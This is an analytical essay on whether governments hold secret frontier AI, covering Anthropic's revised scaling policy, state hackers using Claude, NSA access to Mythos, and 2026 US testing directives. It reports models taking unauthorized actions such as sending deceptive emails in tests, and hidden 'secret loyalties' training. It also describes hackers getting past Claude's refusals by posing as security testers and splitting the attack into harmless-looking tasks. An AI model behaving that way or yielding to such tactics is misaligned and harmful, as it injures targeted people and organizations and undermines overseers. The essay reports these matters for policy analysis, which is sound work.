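Critics of Anthropic's change object mainly to the loss of a firm promise. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One commenter on the post answered that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was still a massive change. A separate critique, *Anthropic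 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on the old promise and that breaking it will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other.

The change also makes Anthropic's conduct harder to check. Under the old promise, an outsider needed to know what Anthropic's models could do and how well it protected them. Checking the new commitments also requires knowing what its competitors have, including any that operate in secret.

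### A confidential briefing

Suppose US intelligence officials tell the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that a foreign government has secretly trained a model comparable to the labs' best, with much weaker safeguards. The officials don't show them the underlying intelligence and forbid the labs to repeat the claim. Suppose also that Anthropic is holding back a highly capable model because it seemed to be the only developer with one, and that OpenAI has a model rated Critical for cyber operations.

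How much should the briefing change a lab's mind? Assume, for illustration, that the lab previously saw a 5% chance that such a program existed. Officials would give this warning 80% of the time if the program were real. They would give it 10% of the time if it weren't, because they had misread the intelligence or wanted the lab to move faster. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the program exists is now

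$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

On these numbers, the claim is still probably false, but a 30% chance of a comparable foreign model makes it hard for Anthropic to say it has clear evidence of being alone. Anthropic could decide that it no longer believes it has a lead, which would end its commitment to delay. It would still have to weigh the model's risks against its benefits in a Risk Report, and it could choose to keep waiting.

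Anthropic's recommendations would also give it a reason to tighten security. They call for protecting the most capable models against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime, and a secret state program would be such an attacker. The same briefing could therefore justify both guarding the weights more closely and releasing the model sooner.

Outsiders might see only that Anthropic had redacted part of its report. For a highly capable model, Anthropic must get an outside review if the redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewer receives the full report, except mainly for material Anthropic can't legally share, which would include the classified claim. The reviewer could publicly object to the omission but couldn't test the claim. Anthropic also promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which it probably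 couldn't do if the report contained classified intelligence.

OpenAI has much less room to act on the briefing. An unsupported warning is hardly rigorous confirmation, especially if the program probably doesn't exist. Even with conclusive evidence, OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had lowered its safeguards and share information showing that they were still better than the foreign program's. The framework doesn't specify who must receive that information, so the company might argue that telling officials was enough.

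The condition about overall risk is another obstacle to relaxing safeguards. If a reckless company releases a dangerous model, criminals can already use it, and OpenAI can argue that its own restrictions no longer prevent much harm. Criminals can't use a model that a foreign government keeps in its own data center, so if OpenAI responded to that model by relaxing the safeguards on its public product, it would give them a new capability.

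Google DeepMind could treat the briefing as evidence that other organizations hadn't adopted similar safeguards. Under the February 2025 wording of its safety policy, that could be a reason not to apply its own. The policy's warning about other organizations didn't require the company to prove that they lacked similar safeguards or to announce its decision.

The four independent evaluators now working inside OpenAI could help with part of this. One of them, METR, is examining alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. The evaluators might notice weaker safeguards, but they can't inspect a foreign data center. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also worries that a company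 could game its risk reports, and a secret justification would make this easier.

### If the claim is false, or nobody makes it

Now suppose the foreign program doesn't exist. The labs have the same briefing and evidence as they would if it did, so their policies permit the same decisions. Anthropic could end a delay in response to a rival that doesn't exist. OpenAI's requirements, if its leadership applies them strictly, should prevent it from lowering its safeguards. Anthropic's board and trustees might ask hard questions, but they would depend on the same officials for answers.

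Anthropic might be able to correct the mistake later, because its Risk Reports must review, in light of new information, certain earlier decisions to use models internally. But the next report could be six months away, and the officials would have to admit their error before the company could take it into account. By then, customers might already be using the model.

The opposite failure occurs when the program is real and nobody tells the labs. OpenAI cannot confirm a rival it doesn't know about, so it keeps its safeguards. Anthropic sees no close competitor and may delay its model for months because it believes it is ahead. The delay still protects the public from the risks of Anthropic's own model, but the state program continues with weaker safeguards, the outcome Anthropic wrote its new policy to avoid.

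## State hackers and spy agencies using commercial models, 2025–2026

In the example of the confidential briefing, the labs had to judge whether a secret foreign model existed without seeing it. The public has the same problem, but it can see some of the AI that states choose to use. In 2025 and 2026, hackers apparently working for China and American spy agencies both used Claude, Anthropic's commercial model. The American agencies made an effort to get the newest version, which suggests that they had nothing better. There is much less evidence about China.

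Some people outside the AI field believe that the US government already has secret models more powerful than the labs'. There is precedent for this, since the American military got most advanced technology before anyone else in the 1960s. People who follow AI closely mostly disagree, because they doubt that a government could hide the spending, data centers and hiring that a frontier model requires. Many of them accept that agencies may have privileged access, and some think a narrow lead is possible, so the dispute is about whether the government has a general lead independent of the labs.

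### A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. It spent ten days tracing the activity to a group it named GTG-1002, and in November it published an account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and Anthropic confirmed that they broke into "a handful".

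The hackers chose the targets and let Claude do most of the remaining work, 80 to 90% by Anthropic's estimate. They stepped in mainly to approve major decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to attacking it and what to steal. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defenses and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. This worked until the persistence of the activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then banned the accounts and alerted the authorities and the affected organizations.

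The group's choices would be odd if it had a better model at home. It sent its operations through an American company that could read the traffic and report it. It also used a model whose output often exaggerated its findings and sometimes included invented ones, such as stolen passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check the results. They relied overwhelmingly on free hacking tools and focused their own engineering on connecting those tools to Claude.

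Security researchers disputed much of Anthropic's account. Some called it "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Others thought Anthropic had played down the human role, as TechRadar reported in *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarizes a more technical objection, that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. That objection became weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, though that doesn't prove Claude could have done the same in September 2025.

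Anthropic also left out the technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the hackers' computers. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that other organizations need such traces to check whether the same group attacked them. American and allied cyber agencies had recently published traces of this kind in a warning about Chinese hackers.

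The attribution to China is the claim that matters most for judging who is ahead, but Anthropic didn't explain how it reached that conclusion, a criticism covered in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had no evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs cyberattacks, more cautiously attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus" in *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. Anthropic may have had good evidence in its account records that it preferred not to publish, but if the attribution is wrong, the case isn't evidence of the Chinese state's AI capabilities.

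Even if Anthropic was right, "state-sponsored" covers groups ranging from military units to hired contractors. A government with a secret frontier model would probably give very few of them access to it.

### Why labs see only the states that use their products

GTG-1002 was one of many such cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Claude for surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant used it to build a data-collection system for the national security authorities. Frudd's *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*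 (2026) reports that Iran also used Anthropic's models to track US Navy ships. Microsoft and OpenAI have reported similar uses of AI by groups linked to foreign states.

A lab can only report on its own customers, so these reports do not establish that states everywhere depend on commercial models. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of GTG-1002 that it sees only how people use Claude.

Suppose nine states use commercial AI models for hacking, and a tenth uses a secret model that is better than all of them. Even if the labs caught all nine and published everything they knew, every case in their reports would involve a commercial model. The reports would be the same if the tenth state had no AI. This is a selection effect, because the labs' way of collecting evidence leaves out the case that would show a hidden state lead.

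The labs miss other cases too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a state can download the model and run it on its own computers without the developer knowing. Careful users of commercial models may also escape notice. GTG-1002's persistence exposed it, and a more patient group might still be operating undetected. Anthropic argues that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across frontier models. It can't establish this from records of Claude alone, though it may be true of other labs' models.

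Victims could provide less biased evidence, since they can notice an attack whatever AI the attacker used. But intruders usually leave behind tools and network addresses, which seldom reveal what model planned the intrusion. Even if an attack was unusually fast or clever, the victim might not know whether it was the work of a secret model, a commercial one or a talented team.

The labs' records are more informative about their Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. According to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. If the accusation is true, Alibaba evidently thought Claude was better than its own models at something worth copying. But the accusation comes from a rival and concerns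 a company, not the Chinese state. A state program that was ahead of Alibaba would have no need to copy Claude and would not appear in Anthropic's records.

### American agencies and Claude Mythos

The evidence about the United States comes mostly from officials and from people who spoke to reporters, so it doesn't depend on what a lab can see.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for wider release. According to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), they included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified American networks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios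 could not establish what the NSA did with Mythos, though most other users were using it to search their own systems for weaknesses.

Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyber agency, was not on Anthropic's list of organizations with access. It may therefore be hard to infer what one American agency has from what another has.

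The military also wanted to run commercial models on its top-secret networks. In an internal email, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, announced a task force to work out how to do this safely. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report, attributes the hurry to new models that can find security flaws faster than the best human hackers.

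On June 11, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". He said he had heard this from Rudd, who wasn't there to confirm it. The Banking Committee's page for the hearing, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, from an industry association, two think tanks and a research institute.

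An unnamed official later gave a more limited account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that it had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, an official also told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood Rudd and that the work was red-teaming, an authorized attempt to break into a system to improve its security.

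The official's account is more plausible than Warner's. Security teams often find flaws that they can't immediately use, and someone repeating a conversation could easily turn "found weaknesses in" into "broke into". But the official was anonymous and had an obvious reason to make classified networks sound safer, and no public test report confirms either account.

The day after Warner spoke, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers. Parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One, though the agency may have kept earlier versions. *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, from IBTimes UK, reported that allied governments also lost the newest models but kept Mythos Preview, and that there were talks to restore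 the spy agencies' access. Even with privileged access, the NSA could lose a model it relied on because of a dispute between the White House and the supplier, which couldn't have happened with a model of its own.

The NSA's interest continued after June. In August, its deputy director said that it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By then, the agency had a leading role in a voluntary testing program that grew out of a June executive order. In September, its cybersecurity chief said that AI would speed up work that took analysts days or weeks, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It would be strange to describe this as a hope for the future if analysts already had a secret model that did it well, though he wouldn't have mentioned such a model in public.

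The labs even seemed to be ahead of the NSA in cryptography, the agency's traditional specialty. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to find a new theoretical attack. Future quantum computers could use it against encryption designed to resist them, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA and two other federal bodies said recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. But the NSA may have already known about some of these weaknesses. It would have had good reason to keep them secret and then issue the same warning once the companies found them.

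### What the agencies' behavior suggests

If the NSA had a secret general model better than Mythos, it would probably have used that model to search its own classified networks, and Mythos would then have found fewer flaws. Rudd could also have put the secret model on the top-secret networks instead of organizing a task force to bring in commercial ones. Either inference could be wrong, but together they make a secret American lead less likely.

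There are still several ways to reconcile such a lead with what the agencies did:

- *Compartmentalization.* Intelligence agencies share secrets only with people who need them. If a few hundred people knew about the secret model, thousands of others would sincerely ask for Mythos.
- *Cover.* An agency that suddenly lost interest in the best commercial models would make people suspicious, so it might keep buying them.
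- *Defense.* Anthropic expected comparable hacking tools to become widely available within six to 24 months. The NSA would want to know what Mythos could do to American networks, even if it had something better.
- *Narrow tools.* The agency might have a superior system for breaking codes and still need Mythos to write software.

Cover could explain a public request for access, but Rudd announced his task force in an internal email. He might have expected the email to leak, as it did within two weeks, but that seems too elaborate a way to protect a secret. Defense explains the red-teaming very well, but it doesn't adequately explain wanting commercial models on top-secret networks for everyday work. The possibility that the agencies have narrow tools is the hardest to dismiss, because nothing they did in 2026 shows that they lack specialized systems.

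Bayes' rule, which gave the 30% in the briefing example, can show how much all this should change someone's mind. The numbers here are again only illustrative. Suppose a person starts with a 5% belief that US agencies have a secret general model superior to the labs' best. If there is no such model, the agencies would almost certainly seek commercial ones, so the probability of seeing what they did is 0.95. If the model exists, they might still do so for the reasons above, but this is less likely, say 0.3. The chance that the secret model exists is then

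$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.3}{0.05 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.015}{0.9175} \approx 0.016$$

The person's belief should fall from 5% to about 1.6%. The result depends heavily on the starting belief and on how well ordinary purchases would hide a secret program. The table varies both and keeps the 0.95 fixed.

| Chance that agencies with a secret model would still seek commercial ones | Starting from 5% | Starting from 50% |
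|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 4.2% | 46% |

Someone who already thought a secret model quite likely can reasonably still think it possible after seeing the same evidence. Someone who also expects agencies to be good at concealment will hardly change their mind. The public argument continues partly because the two sides start from different beliefs about how much governments can hide.

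The April purchase, the task force and the August request aren't independent evidence, because a secret model that most of the NSA didn't know about would explain all three. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the rule again for each news story. Doing so with the same probabilities would shrink 5% to less than 0.2%.

The calculation also applies only to the United States. The NSA's enthusiasm for Mythos is almost no evidence about what China or Russia has built. For China, GTG-1002 is much weaker evidence against a secret model, because other Chinese groups would probably go on using Claude even if one closely guarded program had something better. If the probability of seeing such a group use Claude is 0.95 without a secret Chinese model and 0.85 with one, seeing it lowers a 5% belief in a secret model only to about 4.5%.

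Other evidence about foreign states is ambiguous. At the June 11 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a New York Times report that nearly every branch of the Chinese military had sought Nvidia's chips, according to the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). An army might want those chips because it is behind or because it is building something large. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in October that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had "significant technical capability" and that America needed to "stay ahead of them", as Frudd reports. Clayton sees secret intelligence, so his apparent belief that America leads deserves some weight. But he heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, was arguing for staying in the race, and gave no evidence that anyone could check.

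Better evidence of a hidden state lead would have to come from outside the labs' customer records. Investigators might find a series of intrusions that no commercial model of the time could have carried out, even with expert help. Leading researchers might take government jobs and stop publishing, or an agency might stop asking for new commercial models while its own results kept improving. Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but several in the same country would be hard to dismiss.

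## Classified testing and secret oversight under US directives of 2026

A government that tests the labs' unreleased models can learn what they can do before anyone else outside the labs, and can keep the results secret. It can therefore know more than the public about frontier AI without building the best model itself. In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that could put the US government in this position. An executive order on June 2 set up classified tests of the labs' models and put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models need special handling. A memorandum on June 5 told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and allowed them to develop their own.

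### The executive order, step by step

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May. The White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, and he told reporters he "didn't like aspects of it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

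The official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to design the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber agency, but they have no veto.
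3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models, and it gives the government no power to delay a model that does alarmingly well on the tests. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold.

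A developer may learn very little about how its model performed. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order is ambiguous about who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, told two White House officials in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the NSA director decides, but the sentence he relied on may refer only to the threshold. On either reading, a lab could hand over a model, be told that it was a covered frontier model, and never learn which tests it had passed.

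There are good technical reasons for keeping the tests secret. Developers can train on published tests, deliberately or by accident, and a realistic cyber test may contain a working attack on software that people still use. The public tests are also too easy. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He thought the field was still very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. If the NSA can write better tests, it will have the only good measurements. These reasons justify hiding the test questions, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the threshold.

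### A framework the public can't read

The 60-day deadline fell on August 1. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the administration had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Three days later, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to it.

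The press has reported some of the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, not early versions. By mid-October the White House still hadn't published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies such as Britain could lose the chance to test American models before release.

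The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The omission is odd because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copies of it. One likely reason is that several leading open-weight developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese and unlikely to send the NSA a model before release. American officials can also test these models after release without the developers' permission. Budd pointed out that the Commerce Department's testing center published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May.

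According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House largely left out American companies that publish their weights when it previewed the framework, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published. Nolan reported that some of the excluded companies fear losing customers to closed models that look "government-approved". Exclusion might also help companies that are trying to catch up, since they would have fewer regulatory obstacles.

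Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out formal licensing, but labs have other reasons to cooperate. The restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June followed a dispute over a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, according to The Next Web (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. The dispute concerned export controls, not the new framework, but any lab that watched it might decide that volunteering a model was safer than refusing.

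It is less clear how much testing has taken place. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke in August of wanting access to all models but didn't reveal whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government system, or letting a model search classified networks for flaws. An agency that uses an online service sees only the model's answers, and the company can see the agency's questions, whereas an agency with its own copy can study the model in private.

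He also cites a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA also decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool, so it is a prospective user of the models it judges.

The civilian testing center lost its public role just as the NSA took on this work. Responding to reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings, Budd argued in his letter that the center's work had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. By November, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics feared that the White House would soften the center's findings to please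 the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more money.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives outsiders another way to examine the labs. On December 3, officials and six companies set dates for carrying it out, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) adds that the controls will cover cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.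 The companies choose their own auditors, and none of the reported terms require the NSA to tell those auditors what its tests have found.

### Hidden capability and hidden knowledge

A state has hidden capability if it has an AI system that outsiders don't know about. It has hidden knowledge if it knows things about AI systems, including ones it doesn't own, that outsiders don't. A hidden state lead requires hidden capability, whereas classified testing produces hidden knowledge, which is much cheaper to acquire.

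Suppose five labs each have an unreleased model. Each lab knows its own model well but has seen only the public versions of the other four. If all five volunteer their models, the NSA can run them through the same 200 secret tasks and rank them. It may also get versions that the public never will. According to NIST (2026), which oversees the civilian testing center, developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the center's agreements allow testing in classified settings. The government would then know more about the frontier as a whole than any of the labs, without having trained a model.

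This could affect the labs' own safety policies. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. After ranking the five models, the NSA might have that evidence. But the order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules to protect what developers hand over, so the NSA probably couldn't tell Anthropic how far behind the others were. Anthropic might then release a model that it would have delayed under its policy if it had seen the evidence.

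The government would still learn about new models late. OpenAI would already have been using GPT-4 for five months if the government had received it 30 days before release. A lab might also keep a model permanently for its own research, and the government might never see it because the framework favors models that are nearly ready to launch.

The agencies also need hardware to run the models they receive. In May, a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips on classified cloud networks made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

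Under the reported terms, models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the 30-day review, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, government testers could have freer access to a model for a month than most of the people who built it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The word might instead refer to government employees, in which case the limit is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

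Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes results, so the US government isn't the only source of this knowledge. The Institute reported that in tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as sending deceptive emails, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

### When the tester is behind, and when it is ahead

The White House seems to believe that its agencies are behind in AI. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), issued on June 5, Trump told them to buy the newest models faster so that national security staff would no longer have less capable AI than the public. The agencies' pursuit of Mythos also suggested that their own models were behind.

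A government that is behind the labs in AI learns from them by testing their models. It finds out which attacks will soon be possible and can repair its networks beforehand. It has a strong reason to measure accurately, because its defenses depend on the results. Its main weakness is that it depends on the labs, which know their models better than the testers do and decide which ones to submit. It may also be slow to warn the public about a capability that its own hackers want to use.

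Suppose the NSA secretly has a model that solves 150 of the 200 tasks, while the best lab model solves 90. The director can defend almost any threshold. If he sets it at 80, the lab's model qualifies, and the lab may let the NSA inspect the closest rival to the agency's own model before release. If he sets it at 120, no commercial model qualifies, and the public may conclude that AI hasn't yet reached a dangerous level, although the director knows of a model that has.

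An honest agency with no model of its own might choose the same numbers. Outsiders can't see the tasks, the threshold or the scores, so they couldn't tell from a decision to designate a model, or not to, whether the NSA had a better one. The order also doesn't require the agency to test its own models on the benchmark or report the results to anyone.

A lead would also make it harder for the NSA to give warnings. Its secret model might find a flaw in widely used encryption software, which the agency then exploits. If a lab's model found the same flaw during testing, the NSA would lose a source of intelligence by warning the software's maker. The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies make the decision together. The June order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate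 the repair of flaws, but no similar procedure for deciding when to reveal what an AI model can do.

The government could make its benchmark easier to check without publishing the tests right away. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and the threshold, then release the originals a few years later so that anyone could confirm officials hadn't changed them after seeing the results. It could also let an allied institute run the same tests. NSPM-11 leaves some room for openness, since it directs the NSA to prepare standard testing methods for White House review before publication "where appropriate". But even a benchmark that everyone could check wouldn't reveal a model that the NSA had never entered in it.

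### Who could oversee a state program

NSPM-11 directs agencies to prefer commercial or open-source AI. They may customize it or develop AI internally when a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations". An agency that wanted its own model could probably meet this condition, because almost any intelligence work has security limitations.

The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. Most of the checking, however, happens inside the executive branch. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping the use of AI lawful. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days to issue the detailed rules, and a classified annex was due at the same time. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence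 Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the Committee on National Security Systems as an interagency body dating from 1990. NSPM-11 never mentions Congress or inspectors general, although it doesn't reduce their legal powers.

The memorandum also weakens a check from outside government by reducing the leverage of suppliers that object to how an agency uses their models, as Anthropic did. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or change it substantially without their approval. Where the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, a provision that Crowell & Moring highlighted for its clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Agency heads can grant exceptions for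 up to a year, which they report only to two White House advisers. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden issued in October 2024, and its accompanying guidance. Biden's guidance banned some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses. His memorandum also asked the NSA to develop classified tests of AI cyber threats, so that part of Trump's order was not new, but Biden made the civilian center the labs' main contact for testing. Biden's rules would have been a better check on a secret program than Trump's, but they still had a large gap, because an inventory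 of uses wouldn't list a powerful model that an agency had trained but not yet used.

The table shows what each possible overseer could do about a secret program inside a US agency.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| White House officials | Whatever agencies report, including classified work | Changes to the program, or its end, if the president agrees |
| Inspectors general | Agency records and staff, including most classified material | Documents and answers, but not changes |
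| Congressional committees | Classified briefings and budgets | Testimony, regular reports and, through Congress, an end to funding |
| The civilian testing center | Models that labs volunteer | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company that hired them | Nothing from the government |

Inspectors general are the best placed to discover a program that breaks the rules, because they work inside the agencies and also report to Congress. But the defense secretary can block the Pentagon's inspector general from some audits that involve intelligence or military plans, as long as Congress gets an explanation. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Inspectors general check whether an agency has followed its rules, so they would not find a violation in a highly capable model if no rule limits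 capability.

Congress has more power but can use it only on programs it knows about. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, agreed to stop asking about a huge plant in Washington State after the war secretary told him it was part of a secret project. The plant was being built to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Congress has since created permanent intelligence committees, and the law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. For the most sensitive military programs, though, the defense secretary may brief only a few committee leaders. Most of those leaders would need to consult outside experts about AI, but they can't easily do so about what they hear in these briefings.

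Intelligence chief Jay Clayton heads the Super Intelligence Force, which has coordinated federal AI policy since October. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton had 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and the group will also review how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton and Michael are well placed to know about a secret program, but they also help lead the departments most likely to run one.

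### Safeguards for a centralized government project

Some people want the government to build frontier AI openly as a national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Supporters argue that a single project could protect model weights better than several companies could and wouldn't have to race against domestic rivals.

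The main objection is that it would give a few officials control of the most capable AI in the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, warns about a leader with exclusive access to powerful systems, and about "secret loyalties", hidden training that makes a model serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. It recommends auditing models for such loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no one person can use them unchecked.

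A government project could apply these ideas in several ways. Evaluators who don't answer to the project's director could write the tests and have the legal power to stop a training run. Officials from two agencies could each hold half of the credentials needed to copy the weights. Congressional staff with security clearances could receive logs of who used the model and for what, and use the model themselves, since they might need one that capable to understand the logs. Representative Lori Trahan has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". She was talking about the labs, but her argument is stronger for a government project, which has no competitors, customers or outside investors to question it.

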